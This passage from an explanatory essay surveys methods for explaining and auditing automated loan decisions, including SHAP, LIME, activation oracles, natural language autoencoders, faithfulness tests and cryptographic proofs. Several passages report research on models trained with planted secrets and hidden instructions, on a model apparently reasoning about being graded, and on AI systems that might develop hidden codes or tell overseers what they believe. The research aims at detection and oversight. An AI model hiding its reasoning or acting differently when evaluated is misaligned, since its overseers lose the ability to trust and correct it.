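If the decision system is itself a language model, the lender can prompt it to explain its decisions. The same model then produces both the decision and the explanation, so no second algorithm is involved. The explanation may be wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives examples from two small language models that classified financial records. Each generated an explanation in which higher values of some input pushed its answer up, while the SHAP scores showed them pushing it down. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) therefore treats a model's stated reasons as claims to check against SHAP.

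In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring influence separately, much as an auditor examines a company's receipts instead of asking whether its transactions were legitimate. Their prototype consults five sources of information and recommends a career to a fictional student. Software that generates no text then scores each source from 0 to 1. The score generally combines the source's similarity to the final answer, its similarity to the model's reasoning steps, and how directly the source reached the answer.

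The student's social-media profile had no reasoning steps to compare it with, so only two measures counted. It scored 0.68 for similarity (weighted 0.8) and 1 for directness (weighted 0.2), giving a total of 0.74, the highest of the five. When the user excluded the profile and ran the system again, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist.

The argument for independence is sound, but the score measures resemblance, not influence, as Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lending assistant reads a credit report and a bank statement that list the same debt. Both will resemble a refusal that mentions the debt, although removing either one might not change the decision. The scores can also be too close to support a conclusion. In an investing example, the four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, yet Anbalagan and colleagues take the order as a sign that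 company finances and economic conditions drove the advice more than the news did.

Running the system without a source is much better evidence than similarity scores, because it is an intervention. The researchers tried this in three invented scenarios, and each time removing the highest-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the lowest-ranked one. A lender could report the results of such removals instead of similarity scores, though this would require extra runs. A language model could then write the letter, provided the letter made no claims beyond those results.

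### Reading internal states

Influence scores describe how a system responds to its inputs, but an auditor may want to know how the system gets from those inputs to its output. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. An algorithm that writes explanations from activations needs access to the network's internals, and it cannot be used on a credit model made of decision trees, which has no activations. The methods below were all designed for language models, which a lender might use to assess documents.

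In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to describe the individual units, or neurons, of another. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with how strongly a neuron in the older GPT-2 XL responded to each word. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to, such as a topic. They then gave GPT-4 only the description, had it predict the neuron's responses to other text, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real responses. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and of about 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

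GPT-4 received only examples of when a neuron responded, with no information about what the network did with the response. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a description that works well on one set of texts may fail on another. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a system that writes descriptions without example texts. It describes a feature, which is a pattern of activations that another method has isolated, from the pattern alone.

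In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed a more direct approach, LatentQA, in which they trained a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data came from artificial conversations in which a model had hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The model being trained received activations from a conversation and had to answer questions such as what tone the assistant was using.

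Karvonen and colleagues added two kinds of training to make the method more general. Their models, called Activation Oracles, also answered yes-or-no questions about texts and predicted the words before or after the point where an activation was recorded. They used about a million examples in all. To present an activation *v* to the oracle, they added it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the question, scaled to the same size:

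h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles were tested on models with planted secrets. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. With models that followed a hidden instruction, it identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including those that needed only black-box access.

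An oracle may succeed by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that, a shortcut called text inversion. If a lender's language model reads an application that mentions a missed payment, an oracle can probably report the missed payment from the model's activations, but this doesn't show that the missed payment affected the decision. To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented people's biographies and then gave them only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

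These results show that oracles can recover information that isn't in the text, but the oracles were wrong far more often than right. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles' guesses are often incorrect and come with no indication of uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented content, vague answers and explanations whose faithfulness can't be verified among the oracles' problems. It proposes training on better conversations and using activations from more layers and positions.

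### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, largely replaced question-and-answer training with a test of whether the description contains enough information. Their method uses two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into text, and a reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to recover the activation as *ĥ*. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the two are closer:

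reward = −(1/d) Σ (hⱼ − ĥⱼ)²

Here *d* is the number of values in the activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the verbalizer writes "an applicant with debts and a missed payment". If the reconstructor returns (2.8, 1.2), the reward is −(0.04 + 0.04)/2 = −0.04. If the verbalizer adds the false detail "who recently divorced" and the reconstructor returns the same values, the reward is still −0.04, so training does not penalize the addition.

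*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better than the descriptions at sorting them into categories. A description can distinguish one activation from others while containing little true information about it.

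Anthropic has used these autoencoders to audit its own models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) say in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the autoencoders helped researchers during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about being graded, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects to a similar interpretation, that an activation represents the model's belief that it is being tested, because an activation that represented only the format of a test question would pass the same checks.

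Bazzani and Mossing, working at or with Anthropic, designed harder tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it to identify a blog author's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed information that the model held but left out of its direct answers. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the advantage may not carry over to more capable models.

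Another of their tests is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A language model then judged, from the autoencoder's description alone, whether the square had caused the wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes they made to the method clearly helped.

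They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and others, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, did no better than reading the conversation. A lender that wants to know whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision should therefore enter a smaller debt and run the system again.

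The autoencoders' descriptions also contain many made-up claims. To reduce these, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the verbalizer's claims against the text, with rewards for true claims and penalties for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they continued for longer, the descriptions became vague and noncommittal, which also avoids false claims.

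### When people reward what they believe

A lender might ask its staff to rate the letters and train the writer on their ratings. The writer would then learn to give reasons that the staff believe, whether or not they are true. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether any training method could reliably avoid this. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To make good predictions, it represents what is happening in the vault. They want to train a second model, the reporter, to read this representation and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

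People can label the answers when the camera gives them a clear view, but a thief could take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The table compares a reporter that translates the system's internal representation with one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say.

| What happens | A person would say | Translating reporter | Person-imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
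| Nobody touches the diamond | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens | It's there | It's gone | It's there |

The reporters give the same answers whenever the camera can be trusted, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. Adding cases where the lens is covered makes the problem worse, because people would mark the true answer as an error.

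Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the translating reporter and found a plausible situation in which each would fail. One way is to penalize complicated reporters, since imitating a person is complicated. But if the system represents the world very differently from the way people do, translation could be even more complicated. A penalty on computing time has the same weakness. Another way is to give people AI assistants that help them notice the photograph. This would improve the labels, but the reporter could learn to predict what an assisted person would say, and a cleverer thief might fool the assistants too.

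Trainers could also penalize contradictory answers, but a reporter that imitates a sensible person can be consistent and still wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used consistency without human labels, by searching a model's activations for a pattern that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, as truth does. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that many other patterns meet this condition. When the researchers added a character's opinion to the text, the search could find the opinion instead of the truth.

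Another proposal rewards the reporter for answers that help another AI system with a task. The two systems might then develop a code in which ordinary-looking sentences carry information that people can't read. Natural language autoencoders resemble this proposal, because the verbalizer is rewarded for helping the reconstructor. Nobody has to find the description convincing, which removes one incentive to tell people what they already believe. However, the verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from summaries written by Claude, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and this could make the descriptions sound plausible before reconstruction begins. Bazzani and Mossing's fact-checker also brings back a judge. It can reward only claims it can verify from the text, which an auditor could verify without the autoencoder.

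Christiano, Cotra and Xu rejected any proposal that failed in a single conceivable case. A method that fails their test might still work on existing systems, and researchers can check this by training models to hold secrets that the researchers already know. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test on twelve models, each trained to hint at a hidden word. The autoencoders were trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that an autoencoder could usually read a lightly retrained copy of its original model. But researchers planted these secrets through narrow training, and a model may represent what it learns in ordinary training differently.

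The lender doesn't have to solve this problem for many claims in a loan letter, because it can check them by rerunning the system. The problem is hardest for questions that no rerun would settle, such as whether a language model that approved a loan had represented the applicant's payslip as a forgery.

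## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The simplest test of an explanation is whether someone can use it to predict what the decision system does when the inputs change. Suppose a checker makes 200 altered copies of a refused loan application. She uses the explanation to predict the decision on each copy, then runs the copies through the lender's system. Her predictions are right for 184 copies, or 92%. But the system refused 180 of the copies and approved only 20, so answering "refused" every time would have been right 90% of the time.

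| Explanation | Right about refusals | Right about approvals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always refused" | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% |
| Explainer A | 180 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 92% |
| Explainer B | 164 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 92% |

Explainer A misses 16 of the 20 changes that would have got the applicant her loan, so it is barely more useful than the constant answer. Explainer B finds all 20, but it also predicts approval for 16 copies that the system refused. If the applicant picked one of its 36 predicted approvals at random and acted on it, she would have a 44% chance of another refusal. A checker should report results for approved and refused copies separately, next to the score for a constant answer.

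She also needs enough copies of the rarer kind, because an explanation that is right about 16 of 20 approvals could have a true success rate of between about 56% and 94%.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this type for LIME, which fits a short formula to the model's outputs near one case. The score counts how often the formula and the model agree on 1,000 points sampled around the case. The paper's variant, BorderLIME, avoids neighbourhoods in which every case gets the same decision. It steps outward in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. By this score, BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME and sometimes more so. With BorderLIME, the applicant would have to be told that the formula describes an application some distance from her own.

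An explanation can match all of a system's outputs and still name inputs the system didn't use. For example, ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have needed race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed without it. To find out whether a system used the named inputs, the checker has to alter them.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

If an explanation ranks the inputs by importance, a checker can remove the top-ranked input and measure how much the model's output changes, then do the same with a low-ranked input. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked input should change the output more.

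The test is more complicated than it sounds, because a loan application can't leave the debts blank and the checker has to substitute another value. The applicant whom the points-based lender refused has debts of $10,000. If the checker substitutes the neighbour's $5,000, the score rises by 11 points. If she substitutes an average of, say, $12,000, the score falls by two points, and she might conclude that the debts had been helping the applicant.

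The order of removal also matters. With someone who owes $5,000 and has a clean record as the baseline, the applicant's Shapley values are −8 for her debts and −3 for her missed payment. A checker who removed inputs in order of rank would replace the debts first, then find that replacing the missed payment changed nothing, and wrongly report that the missed payment had no effect.

Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026), in *FairFRESH*, ran a removal test on a system that recommends foods to members of a household who share a pantry. Their explainer divides the predicted value of each recommendation among five parts of the system, which handle taste, the pantry, dietary advice, popularity and fairness between members. They removed each part, reran the system for 500 simulated households and compared the loss in value with the share the explainer had given that part. The correlation was 0.763 when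 the explainer used Shapley values and 0.597 when it used the Banzhaf index.

They caution that the test removes parts in the same way as the calculation that produced the scores, so it shows only that the scores agree with the system's behaviour under removal. The test and the calculation overlap because the loss from removing one part while the other four remain is one of the quantities that both measures average. With five parts, it has a weight of 1/5 in a Shapley value and 1/16 in a Banzhaf index. Some correlation is therefore built in, and more for Shapley values, which may explain part of their lead. The result also concerns parts of a recommender, not facts about a person. A comparable test of a lender's system might show that its credit-history module mattered, but not which entry in the applicant's history did.

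A checker can make the test more independent by replacing inputs differently from the explainer. If the explainer drew random values from the population, the checker could use values from a similar applicant who got a loan. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a more drastic version by Hooker and others, Remove and Retrain, which trains the model again without the top-ranked inputs. The retrained model doesn't have to handle the strange combinations of inputs that replacement creates. But it is a different model, and it may get the same information from the remaining inputs. Customers and regulators also usually can't retrain the lender's model.

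### Intervening inside the model

A checker with access to a neural network's internals can also test explanations that name something inside it, by changing one of the numbers partway through the computation and seeing what happens to the output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model. They used an existing sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer into 32,768 patterns, most of them inactive at any moment. They then trained a simple classifier on these patterns to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and calculated each pattern's SHAP score for the classifier.

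To find out what the patterns did in GPT-2 itself, researchers strengthened 116 of them one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They compared the results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Score for each pattern | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
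|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Classifier's own weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP indicated moderately well which patterns mattered, but not the direction of their effect. Even the moderate result is fragile, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on random sets of 20 patterns, no correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

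The direction result is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems, because it rests on averaged scores. For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, a pattern's SHAP score on one review is its weight multiplied by the difference between its strength in that review and its average strength in a reference sample. Averaged over thousands of reviews from the same collection, the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains depends largely on chance differences between those reviews and the reference sample. This would explain why the plain weights did so much better. Xie and Al-Moubayed also blame the averaging, and found that SHAP scores for individual reviews tracked direction better, though still weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.14.

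The gap may also arise partly because SHAP and the interventions were applied to different models. SHAP explained the classifier, and its scores for such a classifier are exact. The interventions measured GPT-2, which may not use the patterns as the classifier does. A lender would have the same problem if it trained a classifier on its language model's activations and sent applicants the classifier's SHAP scores.

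### Planting a known reason

None of these tests compares an explanation with the true reasons for a decision, because nobody knows those reasons for most models. Researchers can get around this by building a system that makes decisions for reasons they know, such as the points-based lender. An explainer that gave any weight to the applicant's postcode would fail that test. Datta and colleagues did this by making a model reject women from certain postcodes, and Ribeiro and colleagues by training a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them.

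Xie and Al-Moubayed planted the reason for a decision in the text instead of the model. They added a favourable or unfavourable clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted a sentence's only emotive word. They then checked whether the explainers ranked the changed patterns above randomly chosen ones. A score of 0.5 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

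A deletion may spread its effect over many patterns, changing each too little to detect. The evidence is limited to one model and one task, but a lender whose language model reads applications might check whether its explainer detects a missing payslip as well as it detects a bad reference.

A planted reason can test an explainer only if it affects the model's output as intended. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so in the remaining cases the explainers had to find the cause of a change that GPT-2's output didn't show as expected. Researchers can avoid this more easily by writing the rule into the system, as Datta and colleagues did, but a written rule is usually more clear-cut than anything a model learns from past loans. An explainer that fails on a written rule is unlikely to do better on a real model, though one that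 passes may still fail there.

### Repeating the explanation

A checker should also run the explainer twice on the same application. LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs can give different reasons for one decision. If the main reason changes, either the lender has used too few variants or two reasons are nearly tied, so it shouldn't tell the applicant that one reason was decisive.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the idea from exact repetition to small, harmless changes. These include a little noise in the inputs, a duplicated input, a retrained model and a slight shift in the population. Their index is

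ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after such changes. An explanation that never moves scores 1. They report widespread instability in popular explainers, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the real one.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the applicant owed $5,001 and had one missed payment. If she were compared with someone who owes $5,000 and has a clean record, her debts and her missed payment would each have a Shapley value of about −3. If she paid off $1, her missed payment would stop counting and both values would become zero. The total distance between these two explanations is about 6, so the index is 1/7, or 0.14, although both explanations are exactly right. The index also depends on the units. If the lender recorded each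 point as 0.01, the distance would be 0.06 and the index 0.94, unless the checker first put the scores on a common scale.

An explainer that always gave income as the reason would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored income. In Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark, the measures that did consistently better than SHAP include mutual information, which describes how closely an input and the output are related across the whole dataset and doesn't explain individual decisions. The researchers present their index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

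*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally accurate models use the same two inputs, but one relies more on income and the other on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models. A complete ranking has to put one of the inputs first. A lender can keep any two of these properties but must give up the third. The applicant was refused by one of these models, so she has most to lose if the lender gives up faithfulness. The lender could instead give up completeness and tell her that income and savings are too closely linked to rank.

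### When explainers disagree

Practitioners often compare the output of several explainers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods conflicted, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

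The interviewees cared about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign, but not about the exact numbers, which different methods calculate on different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two explainers give these accounts of one refusal:

| Rank | Explainer C | Explainer D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts, against her | Debts, against her |
| 2 | Income, for her | Income, against her |
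| 3 | Missed payment, against her | Postcode, against her |
| 4 | Postcode, against her | Missed payment, against her |

Agreement between these explainers ranges from poor (0.25) to perfect (1), depending on the measure. Both lists contain the same four inputs, so feature agreement is 1. Three inputs have the same sign in both lists (sign agreement 0.75), and two have the same position (rank agreement 0.5). Only debts have both the same sign and the same position, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The remaining measures compare the order of any inputs the user chooses. Five of the six pairs are in the same order (0.83), and the rank correlation is 0.8.

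Krishna and colleagues applied six explainers to models that predicted reoffending risk and credit risk, and to models that classified news stories and photographs. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally greater for credit risk, where the model had 20 inputs instead of seven, and greater still for news stories, where rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

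Some of the apparent agreement on COMPAS arises because the comparison used the top five of only seven inputs. Any two lists of five must then share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. As with the 92% score, the reader needs to know what a method with no information would score.

Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts to unstated choices, such as what each method compares the case with and which variants it counts as nearby. In the example above, explainer C's output might show that earning more would help the applicant, while explainer D's shows that she earns less than a typical applicant. Both can be true, so a checker should first establish whether the two explanations address the same question.

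The practitioners mostly did not resolve conflicts this way. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 participants, roughly half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Choosing the answer that most methods agree on would be no safer, because methods with similar formulas tend to agree whether or not they are faithful. In part of the GPT-2 study, SHAP and two methods based on the model's gradients correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but all three poorly predicted the effects of Xie and Al-Moubayed's interventions.

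*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explainers agree about it more. A lender might find such a model easier to explain. But if a developer has trained the model for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, and the checker has to rely on the other tests.

### What SHAP scores can't guarantee

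Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common ways of reading attribution scores can be no better than guessing. People often take a positive score to mean that increasing an input would raise the model's output, and a score of zero to mean that the input makes no difference. For example, a clinical-trial study by Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

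Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison data. In a linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

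The data and the model must also meet some conditions. The input must be able to take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the comparison data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as most neural networks do.

An example with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 50, and that half of past applicants scored 20 and half scored 80. The table gives the chance of approval under three models.

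| Model | At 20 | At 45 | At 50 | At 55 | At 80 | SHAP score at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

With only one input, the SHAP score is the model's output at the applicant's credit score of 50 minus the average of its outputs at 20 and 80. The SHAP score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both models 1 and 2, but five more credit points would help the applicant under model 1 and hurt her under model 2. Models 1 and 3 behave identically near her credit score, yet their SHAP scores differ because model 3 gives different outputs for applicants whose credit scores are far from hers.

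Bilodeau and colleagues show that anyone can construct such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it recognises a falling model, and its specificity the chance that it recognises a rising one, each in the worst case. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

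A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, does equally well.

An explanation can still be correct under the theorem, but it isn't guaranteed to be. If the user knows that the model only adds up weighted inputs, SHAP scores do reveal how it behaves. Because the worst case might be rare among models that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

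They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the scores had predicted which way the output would move, or whether it would move much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

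A defender of SHAP could argue that its scores compare the applicant with other people and were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Even so, a letter shouldn't present them in a way that encourages her to read them as advice.

A checker can instead ask a narrower question and answer it by running the model. Suppose the output can't move by more than one percentage point for each 1% change in an input, and she wants to know whether an increase of up to 5% could ever move it by a full point. She tries increases of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A full-point movement needs an increase of at least 1%, and every increase from 1% to 5% is within half a percent of one she has tried. So if any of those increases could move the output by a full point, at least one of her five runs would show a movement of at least half a point.

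The number of runs needed rises quickly when inputs can change together. Trying every combination of five possible changes to each of ten inputs would take nearly ten million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 randomly chosen combinations would detect a one-point movement more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The points-based lender's score has no such limit at $5,000 of debt, where it jumps by six points, so a checker who suspects a threshold has to test on both sides of it.

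### What an outsider can verify

So far, the checker has been able to run the lender's system as often as she likes, but the applicant normally can't. A provider that controls both the decision system and the explainer can make its explanations misleading, so it matters how much outsiders can verify.

A refused loan applicant can verify very little from one decision and one explanation. She can compare the facts in the letter with her own records and check that the stated reason fits the decision. If the letter says that the lender refuses people with incomes under $41,000 and she earns $45,000, something is wrong. But a false letter that fits her case would pass both checks. If the lender lets her submit a changed form, she can also test a counterfactual explanation with a single query.

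Several customers could compare their letters. If one letter says that the lender refuses everyone with certain debts and income, but another customer with the same figures got a loan, the letter's explanation is wrong. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies this kind of audit, in which a group of users or a third party collects decisions with their explanations and looks for inconsistencies. The number of queries needed can be impractically large, especially when the system has many inputs, and depends heavily on how narrow a range of inputs each explanation covers.

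Two explanations can contradict each other only if they make claims about the same case, which becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each explanation holds for a tenth of the range of every input. It then covers one in 10,000 possible applications if there are four inputs, and one in 100 billion billion if there are 20. Real applicants are more alike than random ones, which makes overlap more likely, but two explanations will still seldom apply to the same case. Bhattacharjee concludes that in complex settings, users given a decision and an explanation may have no way to tell whether the explanation was made up.

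Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), the average reduction was significant when the auditor received explanations along with decisions, though the theoretical reduction varied greatly with the type of explanation. *XAudit* leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, so it is most useful to an auditor who already has reason to trust the company's explanations.

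An auditor with direct access can run every test in this section and use her own explainer instead of the company's. She must still verify that the system she tested is the one that refused the applicant. Cryptography can help her do this without forcing the company to reveal its model.

In a system built by Yadav and colleagues, the lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. The lender also fixes the explainer's settings, including the width of LIME's neighbourhood. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her confirm, without seeing the weights, that the committed model and the fixed settings produced both the decision and the explanation.

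The lender and the applicant's side each supply a random number, and the variants that LIME needs are generated from the two. The lender commits to its number in advance and keeps it hidden, and the applicant's side sends its number with her application, so neither side can steer the variants. Proving every step of LIME's fitting procedure would be slow, so the lender instead proves that the resulting formula is very close to the best possible one, because checking this is easier than computing the formula.

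In tests on three datasets about income and credit, producing a proof for ordinary LIME on neural networks took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. These networks had only two layers of 16 units each. BorderLIME proofs took nearly five minutes, because the lender also has to prove that it found the border correctly.

If the lender commits to a width in advance, it can't wait until it has seen an application and then pick the width that gives the most convenient slope, as it could have done for the applicant with a credit score of 38. But the proof establishes only that the lender ran LIME correctly. It can be valid even if LIME's formula describes the model poorly near an applicant's case. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover how the lender trained the model, which would require a separate proof.

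Commitments are therefore most useful with an auditor. The auditor could run the agreement, removal and stability tests once on the committed model, with a proof that each answer came from that model. An applicant could then verify in a fraction of a second that the same model made her decision.

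## What an explanation costs

A lender has to run its decision system many more times to explain a decision than to make one. Exact Shapley values require especially many runs because they take account of every subset of the inputs. Four inputs have 16 subsets, the 13 inputs in the adult data have 8,192, and 20 inputs have more than a million. For each subset, the analyst must also average over the people whose values replace the applicant's. The adult data describe 32,561 people, so an exact explanation of Mr X's result would take about 267 million runs of the model.

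### Sampling

Datta and colleagues estimate the scores by random sampling instead. In each round, a program can pick a random person from the population and a random order of the inputs. It then replaces the applicant's values with that person's, one at a time in that order, and records which replacement changes the decision. Suppose it pairs the applicant the points-based lender refused (income $38,000, debts $10,000, one missed payment) with someone who earns $30,000, owes $5,000 and has no missed payments.

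| Order of replacement | Decision after each replacement | Input that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debts, income | Approve (28), approve (33), approve (25) | Missed payment |
| Income, debts, missed payment | Refuse (14), approve (25), approve (25) | Debts |

An input scores 1 in a round if replacing it turns the refusal into an approval, −1 if replacing it turns an approval back into a refusal, and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the input's average score approaches its Shapley value.

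Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n samples is wrong by ε or more. For samples between 0 and 1,

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the population, so sampling still works when there are far too many subsets to count. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many samples.

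Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples in their experiments, based on a looser bound without the 2 in the exponent. The extra samples were needed because a round can score −1 as well as 1, and the standard inequality requires about 73,800 samples for that wider range. With 37,000 samples, it guarantees an error below about 0.014. This is accurate enough to find a dominant reason for a refusal, but not to determine whether debts at 0.30 or a missed payment at 0.29 should come first in the letter.

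They timed these calculations on an ordinary Intel i7 computer with 4 GB of memory.

| Seconds needed for | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Forest | Kernel support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's Shapley scores | 6.85 | 7.78 | 9.30 | 2,522 |
| Influence on the gap between two groups | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 235 |

The support vector machine is slow because it has to compare every altered application with many stored examples. Explaining a million decisions one after another would take about 108 days for the forest and 80 years for the support vector machine. A lender could spread the forest's work over 108 machines and finish in a day, but the support vector machine would need about 29,000. Answering a regulator's question about a gap between groups takes much less computation than calculating a set of Shapley scores for one applicant, and it has to be done only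 once for the whole population. Datta and colleagues expected to make the program much faster and gave these times only to show that the calculation was practical.

### Fast for trees, hard for neural networks

Researchers have since found ways to compute exact Shapley values with very little computation for models built from decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether debts exceed $5,000, and the results lead to one of its final values, or leaves. Six tests on the way to a leaf can produce only 64 patterns of results. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents WOODELF, a program that counts how many people in the population share each pattern, so that it can treat them as one case.

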